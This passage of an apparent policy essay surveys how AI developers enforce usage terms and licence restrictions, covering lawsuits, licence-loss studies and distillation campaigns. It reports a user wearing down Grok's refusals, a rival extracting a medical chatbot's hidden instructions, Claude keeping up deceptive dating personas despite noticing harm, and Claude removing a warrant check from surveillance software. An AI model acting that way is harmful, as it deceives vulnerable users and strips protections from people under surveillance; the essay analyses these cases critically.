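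| "Undressing" websites (2024) | Bans on harassment in open image models' licences | The sites advertised publicly | San Francisco, under laws on sexual images and unfair competition | Ten sites offline, two settlements |
| Fake Biden phone call (2024) | ElevenLabs' rules against abusive voice cloning | Voters received the calls | US and state authorities, under telephone and election law | $6 million fine, criminal acquittal |
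| Prompts to extract a medical AI's secrets (2025) | The service's terms of access | The developer had a record of the prompts | The developer, for trade-secret theft among other claims | Settled |
| Chinese military researchers' use of Llama (2024) | Meta's ban on military use | The researchers published a paper | Nobody went to court | Meta objected publicly |
| Dating apps run by Claude (2026) | Anthropic's usage policy and regional limits | Anthropic's own investigation | Anthropic, under its terms | Accounts banned |

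### A developer sues its own user

xAI filed its suit on 14 July 2026, in federal court in Texas, against a South Carolina man named Terry Harwood. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. As Brittain (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and tried to make Grok turn them into sexual images. He did this through two accounts between December and February, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

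xAI's account is that its safeguards worked and Harwood wore them down. It says that Grok refused his requests, that he kept submitting altered versions, and that he had opened his accounts under false identities. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) points out what this does for xAI: it moves responsibility from the system to the person typing. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* calls the suit probably the first by an AI lab over how a user used its product. Brittain is more careful and calls it one of the first over explicit material.

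The clauses at issue are about as clear as such clauses get. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes them as forbidding "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualising children. xAI claims a loss of its own through an indemnity clause, under which it wants Harwood to cover the company's costs from his victims' lawsuits. It also wants a court order permanently barring him from Grok.

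Even if xAI wins, other developers may not learn much from the case. Harwood faces criminal charges and had not publicly responded to the civil suit when it was reported. If he never responds, the judge can enter a default judgment without any argument over whether he accepted the terms or whether the indemnity covers this case. An order keeping him off Grok would also not affect images that already exist.

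xAI had reasons to sue that most developers don't have. It was already a defendant in several cases blaming the company for what Grok made, including a class action from January described in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). It is hard to believe it would have gone after one man in South Carolina without them. Henderson and Lemley had argued that cost was not what kept developers out of court, since they are among the largest companies in the world and some lawyers would take such cases for free. They blamed doubts about the law. The Harwood suit suggests that motive matters too.

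Criminal law has done far more than contract law in response to breaches. In a complaint it filed, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. These are the company's own figures, but there has been only a single civil suit to set against those arrests. The difference makes sense because police can act against suspects who never agreed to any terms.

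Investigators need the developer's help. Techdirt reproduces the account of a plaintiff in one of the suits against xAI, who alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abuse images from a childhood photograph of her. She says xAI reported the case but sent only the original photograph, then failed to respond when investigators asked for the generated images and the IP address. If she is right, xAI did not hand over information that would have identified him quickly.

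xAI has also used its terms against a person complaining about Grok. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued the company in New York over sexualised images of herself. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that by going to a New York court she had broken the terms she accepted, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* describes. That dispute concerns where a user may sue, so it does not count as enforcement of a restriction on outputs.

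### Cases that did not depend on the terms

Microsoft has won an injunction over misuse of generated images, but it did not need its content rules to get it. In July 2024 the company noticed that strangers were using its customers' API keys, the passwords that let software connect to its Azure OpenAI service. A group it calls Storm-2139 had collected the keys, built a tool that made the image generator easy to use, and sold access. Buyers made sexual images, including some of celebrities.

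In December 2024 Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unnamed people under the federal hacking statute, the law on digital locks, racketeering law and others. The judge let it seize a website at the centre of the operation and granted a preliminary injunction. Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit wrote in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that members of the group then started guessing at each other's identities online, and that some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. In February 2025 the company named four developers of the tools, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

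The stolen keys made this case easier than most. A group that opened and paid for its own accounts could have made the same pictures, and Microsoft would have had only its terms of service to rely on. The injunction was also preliminary, which means a judge thought Microsoft was likely to win, based on evidence the defendants had barely contested.

People can use open-weight image models without an access key, so the developer has only its licence to enforce. The Stable Diffusion licence, for example, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Henderson and Lemley thought that sexual images made with such models were perfect test cases, because nearly all the licences forbid them, but no developer brought a case.

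In August 2024 San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of sixteen heavily visited websites that turned photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. Tech Policy Press' *People of the State of California v. Sol Ecom, Et Al* (2024) lists five companies and one man among the first defendants, along with fifty placeholders for people the city could not yet name. The City Attorney's Office based the case on laws against revenge pornography and child pornography, and on California's Unfair Competition Law. The model licences were irrelevant to these claims.

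Enforcement has partly worked. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office reported in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) that ten of the most-visited sites were offline or unreachable from California by June 2025. One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop running such sites. Some domain registrars also helped take sites down. Their help may matter more than the payment, because a registrar can act against a site whose owner never appears in court.

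Finding the owners was slow. A later version of the complaint in *People of the State of California v. Sol Ecom, Inc* names five companies and five individuals. When Chiu spoke to Indicator for *San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. Making a site unreachable from California also achieves less than shutting it down, because people elsewhere can still upload a woman's photograph to it.

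Enforcement against deceptive uses has had mixed results. In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell them to stay at home. Pindrop, a voice-security company, traced the audio to software from ElevenLabs, which suspended the account used to make it. The suspension did not affect Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, because he had paid somebody else to make the recording.

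The tool's maker enforced its rules within days, but against the wrong man. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under a law against falsifying the number that appears on the recipient's phone, so he would have been liable even if he had hired a human impressionist instead of using an AI voice. New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025.

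### Settlements, admissions and a military chatbot

Sokhansanj mentions a recent suit in which the plaintiff claimed that getting past an AI system's safeguards with clever prompts amounted to stealing trade secrets. Observers thought the claim highly questionable, but the parties settled before a judge reached it, which left the legal question unresolved. The case is probably *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, filed in Massachusetts in February 2025. OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot that answers doctors' clinical questions, accused a rival of signing up with someone else's health professional identity number and then prompting the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions.

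Those facts would have made a good test, and a ruling either way would have been useful to developers, because the instructions really were hidden and the false credentials made the access look improper. As of May 2026, there was still no published decision on whether training on a rival's outputs can be trade-secret theft, as Tishler (2026) notes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*.

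She also describes a breach that may have come to light in open court. During the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk conceded under cross-examination that his company xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. If the trade press was right in July that the Harwood suit was the first of its kind, OpenAI had not sued over the admission by then. xAI did go to court over its own terms that summer.

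Musk added that using other AI systems to validate one's own is standard practice. Tishler expects defendants to make this argument. Testing a model against a rival's answers and training it on those answers both involve sending many questions and saving the replies. To prove a breach, the plaintiff would have to show how the defendant used the replies, and that information is inside the defendant's company.

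Chinese military researchers were even more open and published what they had done. In November 2024, James Pomfret and Jessie Pang of Reuters reported on a paper by six researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. The team had further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to gather and process military intelligence, and called the result ChatBIT. They used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue for this training, and Reuters could not confirm how capable the system was.

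Meta's acceptable-use policy prohibited military uses and espionage. The company told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized". It added that a single outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI. Meta announced no legal action, and it is hard to see what action would have helped, since the researchers already had the files.

Days later Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security work. The ban on military use now had exceptions for customers Meta chose. That is a defensible policy for an American company, but the ban now stopped only people who had no exception and were inclined to comply.

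### Dating apps that looked like role-play

The most detailed account of a breach comes from a developer's own investigators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than twenty dating apps and then to talk to the people who joined them. The studio aimed the apps at Americans and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people.

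Users of the app swiped through profiles, about three in four of which were Claude, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. Matching and messaging used up a quota that users refilled with in-app coins, so the studio earned more the longer a conversation lasted. The studio gave Claude a sequence of conversational stages for each persona to follow. It also instructed Claude never to admit that the personas were automated, and to deflect requests for a photo or video call.

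The fourth profile belonged to a real person. The studio recruited gig workers for things Claude couldn't do, such as appearing on live video or following a user back on social media, and paid them for each call, follow and message. For messages, a small model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. When no worker was available, the studio's software could play a pre-recorded "video". It also invented likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

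Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or around 36 a day for each persona and about 94 for each person contacted, if there were only 25,000 of them. A human con artist could keep up a conversation like that with only a handful of people. Anthropic had seen a related case in 2025, in which somebody ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for human scammers to send, whereas the studio in the new case mostly operated without human scammers.

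The case is important for output restrictions because it looked ordinary from Anthropic's side. Plenty of legitimate companion apps tell a model to play a character and stay in it, and their users know they are talking to software. The studio's instructions read like those of such an app. The difference was what the person at the other end believed, which an exchange of messages doesn't record. In effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled, Claude answered in character.

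Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the money-making was visible from inside any single exchange, which seems slightly too generous to its safeguards. The signs were faint, but in a few of the sampled exchanges Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and failed to act on it, carrying on in character instead. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or was in acute distress.

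Still, most of the evidence that would have settled the matter was in the advertising, the coin shop and the payments to gig workers, which Anthropic could not see. Other companies saw even less. One provider's model edited the avatar pictures, and a second provider's model suggested replies, rated the attractiveness of faces and moderated photos. Apple and Google reviewed the apps themselves, but the studio had built in an interface that appeared only during store review, when it could also hide its outside payment system. The studio also gave the components of each app different names so that the stores would not link the apps.

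Anthropic doesn't explain what first led it to the studio. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. If that happened here, the studio was caught because of how it bought access to Claude. A studio that told the same lies through one properly registered American account might have kept its access longer.

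Anthropic banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees, and shared its findings with the other AI companies and the app stores. It mentions no prosecution, and no refunds for people who had paid to chat with an AI. The ban did have some effect, because each new message required Claude. Thousands of the studio's personas would have stopped sending messages until it found a replacement model or another way to access Claude.

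A ban does much less when the output is a finished product. In the same report, Anthropic describes a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant from developing the platform further with Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban did not affect the existing platform, which runs on local models on the agency's own machines.

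These cases are weak evidence of how often people break the rules. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it found and are not typical. The other breaches came to light because somebody was careless or had no reason to hide. The Llama researchers, for example, wanted a publication, and the undressing sites wanted customers. The table would not include a company that quietly trained a model on a rival's answers if its chief executive was never cross-examined. It also leaves out people who read a developer's terms and decided not to go ahead.

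### Why open-source licences have a better record

Open-source programmers have sued over licence terms for years, and some have won. The best-known example is Robert Jacobsen, the physicist behind the model-railway software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. In 2008 the appeals court ruled that breaking the licence's conditions could be copyright infringement. The case settled in 2010, when Matthew Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent injunction against copying Jacobsen's code. Because the settlement came after the appeal, the 2008 ruling remained as precedent.

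A later French case ended in February 2024, when the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay more than €500,000 in damages. Orange had used a program by a small firm called Entr'ouvert in a government web portal without following the program's license, the GNU General Public License (GPL). Entr'ouvert had started the case in 2011, so even a strong claim against a defendant that is easy to find can take thirteen years.

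Jacobsen and Entr'ouvert owned the copyright in the code they wrote, while AI developers probably own nothing in what their models produce. The two copyright cases were also easier to prove, because somebody who copies code into a product usually leaves recognisable pieces of it there, which the original author can compare with the source. A person who uses a chatbot's answer to deceive somebody, or to train a model, may leave no such evidence. The defendants were also easier to reach, because Katzer and Orange both had businesses to protect, unlike a man with two false identities.

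Open-source programmers also ask for less. Their licences typically require anyone who passes the code on to credit the author, and sometimes to share the source code of their own version. They do not restrict what the program is used for. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, won't approve a licence that discriminates against any field of endeavour, for example by banning military use or medical advice. The successful lawsuits were therefore about copying and sharing code, and offer little guidance on whether a court would enforce a list of forbidden uses.

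The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, says in its FAQ that a programmer generally can't extend the licence to what people produce with the program, because copyright gives the programmer no say over what people make from their own data. The exception is a program that copies part of itself into its output. GCC, a widely used compiler under the GPL, does this when it turns source code into a working program, so its developers added a special permission that lets people sell the result on their own terms.

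## Do licence restrictions survive as models and datasets are passed on?

Most developers who build an application on a restricted AI model leave the restrictions out of the application's licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, with the software on GitHub that uses them. When a model had an AI-specific licence, such as an OpenRAIL or Llama licence, only 0.4% of the applications using it kept a licence of that kind. Restrictions are kept more often when someone adapts one model into another, but many are still dropped.

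### How common the restrictions are

Responsible AI licences spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 Hugging Face models under them in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, when they made up 24% of all models with a licence. Another 3,566 models used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also lists forbidden uses. Image generators were the largest group, because Stable Diffusion had set the example. The most popular models often did not use responsible AI licences, which ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

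McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had released prominent models or software under such licences. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it, and ordinary open-source licences didn't address this. One said that adapting a licence was "not our expertise". All four had chosen these licences, so the interviews can show why some developers use them but not why most don't.

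The group then built a website that assembles a licence from a menu of clauses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that people generated 308 licences with it between March 2024 and May 2025, not counting obvious tests. Ten clauses are compulsory, including bans on weapons and on faking a real person's appearance without consent. Each of the fifteen optional clauses appears in 13% to 25% of the licences, and the most popular one bans intentionally deceiving others. Nearly half of the licences cover source code, which earlier licences of this type seldom did. Generating a licence takes only a few clicks, so some of them may never have been applied to anything.

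By 2025, licences with use restrictions were losing share to permissive ones. McDuff and colleagues put their share at 12.1% of licensed models, half what it had been, although the number of models under them had grown to nearly 80,000. Jewitt and colleagues, who grouped licences differently, put it at 19% in April 2025. Some developers also dropped the restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, attached them to its V3 model but released its next well-known model, R1, under the MIT licence, which has none.

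Downloads give a better idea of how many people encounter a restriction. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined 2,875 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which account for about half of all downloads. In 2025, models with an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden uses, made up 9.7% of downloads in this group. Models with no documented licence made up 31.2%, about three times as much.

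### From one model to the next

Developers can fine-tune an open-weight model or make an adapter, a small add-on file that changes the model's behaviour. They can also quantise the model, which stores its parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or merge its parameters with those of other models. Flow-down clauses would normally cover the results of all these techniques.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the parent models named on Hugging Face pages to reconstruct family trees among 1.86 million models. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child links. Most of these changes went from restrictive to permissive, whereas careless mistakes would probably make licences stricter about as often as looser.

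Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. But when a derivative of Gemma had a different licence, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which forbids any particular use. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, which would be reasonable given how rarely anyone has sued.

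The 15% is not the rate at which restrictions disappear, because it includes parents that had no restrictions to lose. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, looked for the loss of restrictions directly. They ran automated rules over 908,449 models that had a declared parent or child, and found that 13.2% had lost or relabelled restrictive terms from an ancestor. This figure also includes families that never had any restrictions, so the rate among restricted families must be higher. The type of adaptation made a large difference:

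| Type of adaptation | Parents with no licence | Children with no licence | Links where a permissive licence replaced a restrictive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Quantisation | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |
| Merging | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |

People who make adapters mostly leave the licence blank, while people who fine-tune models are more likely to replace the original licence with a permissive one. Han and colleagues suspect that developers who have put money and private data into fine-tuning think the result is theirs to license as they like. The wrong licence is probably worse for the next recipient than none, because a careful developer has a reason to look further if the licence is missing but will think the question is settled if it is listed as Apache-2.0.

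### From model to application

Licence restrictions are lost most often when somebody puts a model into an application. To find such applications, Jewitt and colleagues took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them. They then checked that the code loaded the model and didn't just name it in a comment. This left 136,375 code repositories, and they used an automated scanner to read the licence files. They also collected the licence labels of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models.

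They could classify both licences for 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 35.5% of these links, the application's licence conflicted with the model's. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result by describing all of the conflicts as permissive terms replacing restrictive ones. By the paper's own breakdown, that happened in about 34% of the links, and the remaining conflicts include permissively licensed models in public-domain projects. In 109,214 links (30%), the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one.

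These numbers depend heavily on one legal assumption. Jewitt and colleagues read AI-specific licences as requiring every application that uses the model to include the original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. When they applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same links, the conflict rates were 1.1% and 3.2%. They argue, fairly, that the older rules don't cover the obligations in AI licences, but their own reading may be too strict for many of these applications.

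A program can use a model without containing a copy of it, because a few lines of code can fetch the model from Hugging Face when the program runs. The scan counted every repository whose code loaded a model. A developer who publishes only those lines has arguably not passed the model on, so the flow-down clause may not apply. The repository's MIT licence may also have been meant to cover only the developer's own code. The 35.5% is therefore better read as the share of applications whose licence gives no adequate notice of the model's terms than as the share that broke a licence.

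The results look much as they would if application developers had ignored the model's licence. AI-specific licences were 0.2% of the licences the scanner found on GitHub, so a retention rate of 0.4% is barely above what chance would produce. Copyleft licences, which require derivatives to stay under the same terms, were kept much more often. They were 6.3% of licences on GitHub, but 25.3% of applications built on a copyleft model had one. This may be because programmers have had decades to get used to copyleft, or because projects already under copyleft prefer copyleft models.

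*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), one of two follow-up studies by the same research group, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It also found that AI-specific licences rarely survive, with only 4.2% lasting from model to application. That is ten times the earlier rate, but the sample was different because it included only models that declare their training data. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model under an OpenRAIL licence, 314 dropped the restrictions. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of chains, but many of those matches are probably coincidence, since most software on GitHub is permissively licensed anyway.

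Developers also neglect requirements that take almost no effort to meet. Permissive licences require people to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label didn't include the licence text. Where a model did have a complete licence and notice, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications preserved the notice. The same developers were fairly careful about their own code, as 74.2% of permissively licensed applications had both a full licence text and a copyright notice. This suggests that developers drop use restrictions mostly because they don't think of a model as having its own terms, and that objecting to the restrictions is unlikely to be the main reason.

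### From Llama 3 to a writing assistant

Han and colleagues trace one model, NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1, back to Meta's Llama 3. Its metadata names three parents, but those were themselves adaptations, and the model has 19 ancestors in all. Llama 3 came with Meta's restrictions. Two later ancestors, Llama-3-Unholy-8B and Llama-3-Soliloquy-8B-v2, added bans on commercial use, and the second also required derivatives to keep the same terms. An automated check flagged restrictive terms as lost or relabelled along the way.

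Suppose a programmer builds a writing assistant on this model and publishes the code under the MIT licence. A small company downloads the assistant and sells subscriptions. One subscriber uses it to write abusive messages to a former colleague. Meta's policy forbids harassment, and the licences of two of the model's ancestors forbid the company from selling the subscriptions.

The person who made the merged model was best placed to know all this. Each of the three parents had a page that led to earlier pages, although following every branch by hand would have been tedious. The programmer could have guessed from the model's name that Meta's licence was involved, but the bans on commercial use were much harder to find because the name gave no hint of them.

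The company saw an MIT licence, which expressly allows people to sell the software. It could have learned more by looking up the model the code loads, but a buyer without technical staff might not know to do that. The subscriber saw a website and probably never knew Llama was involved. The former colleague got a message with no licence attached.

After a model or dataset has been passed on several times, the people most likely to break its licence restrictions are the least likely to have seen them, let alone agreed to them.

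A missing notice doesn't show that anyone has misused the model. The 314 applications that dropped StarCoder's restrictions could all still be complying with them, and most are probably helping people write ordinary code. An application can also reproduce every restriction and still have users who ignore them, as Chinese military researchers ignored Meta's restrictions.

McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, say that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". They suggest public forums for reporting violations, and better methods for identifying models and their outputs. A code scanner can find a restricted model inside a program, but it can't detect what people use the program for. Researchers could read the descriptions of the applications they have already found and count those with a plainly forbidden purpose, such as surveillance. The licence studies didn't do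 this, so there is no estimate of how often people use restricted models in forbidden ways.

### When outputs become datasets

People also pass on model outputs in bulk, as training data. Two well-known collections date from 2023. The Stanford team behind Alpaca published the examples they had trained it on, which were written by an OpenAI model. Other developers collected training data from ShareGPT, a website where ChatGPT users posted their conversations. In both cases, a developer could get thousands of OpenAI's answers without having an OpenAI account.

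A volunteer research group, the Data Provenance Initiative, has checked what happens to the terms on such data. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), covered 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune models. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,717 text datasets and about 200 speech and video datasets. For each dataset, annotators recorded its licence. They then traced the data through repositories, websites and papers to its original sources and recorded the terms there, including those of any model that had generated it.

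OpenAI's models were the most common source of synthetic text. ChatGPT produced 15.0% of the synthetic datasets, GPT-4 14.4%, GPT-3 8.3% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 4.9%. The volume of synthetic text grew from less than 0.1% of the volume of text from online encyclopedias in 2020 to 10% by 2024.

The licences on these datasets were much looser than the terms on their sources. Datasets with a non-commercial licence held 21% of the text, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process). But 99.8% of the text was in datasets with at least one restricted source, and the restriction was often a developer's ban on training competing models. Someone who checked only the dataset's licence would have missed most of these restrictions.

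The 99.8% includes text from websites with restrictive terms, not only machine-written text. The audit also seems to count a whole dataset as restricted if one of its sources is. About half of the text came from encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, which allows commercial use. Longpre and colleagues also group bans on competing models with bans on commercial use, although a company could use ChatGPT's answers to train a spam filter and sell it without competing with OpenAI. The audit is good evidence that dataset licences leave out restrictions on the datasets' sources, but it doesn't show how much training those restrictions forbid.

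The publisher of such a dataset hasn't necessarily done anything wrong either. OpenAI's terms allow users to post outputs and don't require them to pass the restriction on, so it gets lost. Even when a dataset has an AI-specific licence, the next developer often drops it. In the chains that Jewitt and colleagues traced in 2026, such licences carried over from dataset to model 55.8% of the time.

For most models, nobody outside the developer can check whether the training data carried licence restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 listed their training datasets. A developer who trained a model on ChatGPT's answers can avoid disclosing it by leaving the dataset field empty.

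### What the hosting sites do

Hosting sites can act when the original developer can't. Hugging Face can remove a model even if the uploader had no contract with the developer of the model it was derived from. Hugging Face's first terms of service, published in 2021, barely covered moderation. A year later, a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum. Staff had no policy to apply and had to decide in public what to do. They eventually blocked access to the model.

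By 2023 Hugging Face's rules were much more detailed. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) notes that the rules covered content that violates "an applicable License". Hugging Face lets people upload models under any licence they like, so its staff could have to interpret almost any condition a developer wrote.

In August 2023, Hugging Face received a request to remove a model that made the Chinese leader Xi Jinping appear to sing. Someone had built it with a voice-conversion project whose licence prohibited "religious and political activities". Hugging Face disabled the model, citing that clause. It later said the rights holder had made the request, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure.

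In a narrow sense, downstream licensing worked here, because a restriction on the original software stopped someone from sharing a derivative. The case also shows why people might not want hosts to enforce every clause. Satire of a political leader is legitimate in many countries, and the licence gave Hugging Face a reason to remove it without deciding whether it was illegal. In 2021, GitHub had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities, based on Chinese law, and appears to have refused to remove the projects worldwide.

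Such removals were rare. By November 2023, Hugging Face's public list of takedown requests from governments and companies had ten entries, while the site hosted hundreds of thousands of models. The site also asks people to include a licence file with their models but doesn't enforce this, and Jewitt and colleagues found that 93.4% of the models they studied had no such file. They have since proposed that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of a model's ancestors next to its own and warn users when the licences conflict. That would help people like the programmer with the writing assistant, at least where the ancestors are declared.

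Gated downloads give notice more reliably. A developer can require everyone who wants a model to accept its licence and provide contact details first. StarCoder had a gate like this in 2023. Any developer who downloaded it through the gate had agreed to the licence, so at least some of the 314 applications that dropped its restrictions probably came from people who had accepted them. But the gate also partly makes up for the dropped restrictions, because anyone who runs an application that fetches StarCoder from Hugging Face has to accept StarCoder's licence too, whatever the application's own licence says.

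Only about 3.6% of the 2025 downloads that Longpre and colleagues analysed were of gated models. Many people also get models from intermediaries, who convert them into formats that run on ordinary computers. Three of these intermediaries together accounted for more than 22% of downloads of newly released models in the year to August 2025. A converted copy of a gated model has no gate unless the intermediary who uploads it adds one.

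Removing a model from a site doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. When Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, tightened its rules on real people in 2023, one user reported spending an hour downloading all the celebrity models he had liked in case they disappeared. Civitai later launched a storage feature called Vault, which it advertised as a way to keep access to models after the site had deleted them.

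## What providers' records show about training on outputs

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published findings from their own logs about attempts to copy their models, so the ban on training rival models is now the best documented restriction on outputs. This evidence is weaker because the companies that hold the logs are also making the accusations.

### From 100,000 requests to 151 million exchanges

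Google's February case was fairly modest. Someone trying to clone its Gemini model sent the model more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. The same month, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models. It said most of the activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia (Caixin Global, *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026).

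Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reported much larger numbers. Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and the model's answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek.

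MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. A lab can use such grades to train a model by rewarding it for answers that score well. In other prompts, DeepSeek asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders.

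Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The three labs would therefore have broken its rules even if they had never trained models on Claude's answers.

In a June letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Reuters saw the letter, and the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported on it. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic described the operation as the largest known distillation attack.

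Alibaba's count was several times larger by September. That month, in the same report that described the fake dating apps, Anthropic named seven Chinese labs and gave figures for five of them. The last column divides each total by the number of days.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
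| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | not given | not given | – |
| MiniMax | not given | not given | – |

These totals can't be meaningfully added together because they cover such different periods, two weeks for DeepSeek and three months for Alibaba. Alibaba's figure also overlaps with the June letter by about five weeks, so the 28.8 million shouldn't be added to the 151 million. The account numbers are harder to reconcile, because the letter mentioned almost 25,000 accounts, while the September report describes two main pools, one with nearly 5,000 accounts, and doesn't explain how the figures relate.

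DeepSeek seems to have greatly increased its use of Claude. On an average day in those two weeks of July, it sent Claude more than five times as many prompts as Anthropic had attributed to it in total in February. Some of that growth could come from better detection, since Anthropic had spent the months in between building tools to find this traffic.

An exchange in these counts is also not necessarily training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and it also had Claude score and filter other training data. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and to research the design of its models. Alibaba's use is closer to hiring an engineer than to copying answers, but Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it too, under the clause on accessing the service to build a competing product.

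OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a smaller operation. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July, and that on 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. In this campaign and several of those Anthropic described, the operators extracted hidden reasoning, the working that a model produces before its answer and that providers withhold from users.

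### Why the accounts look ordinary

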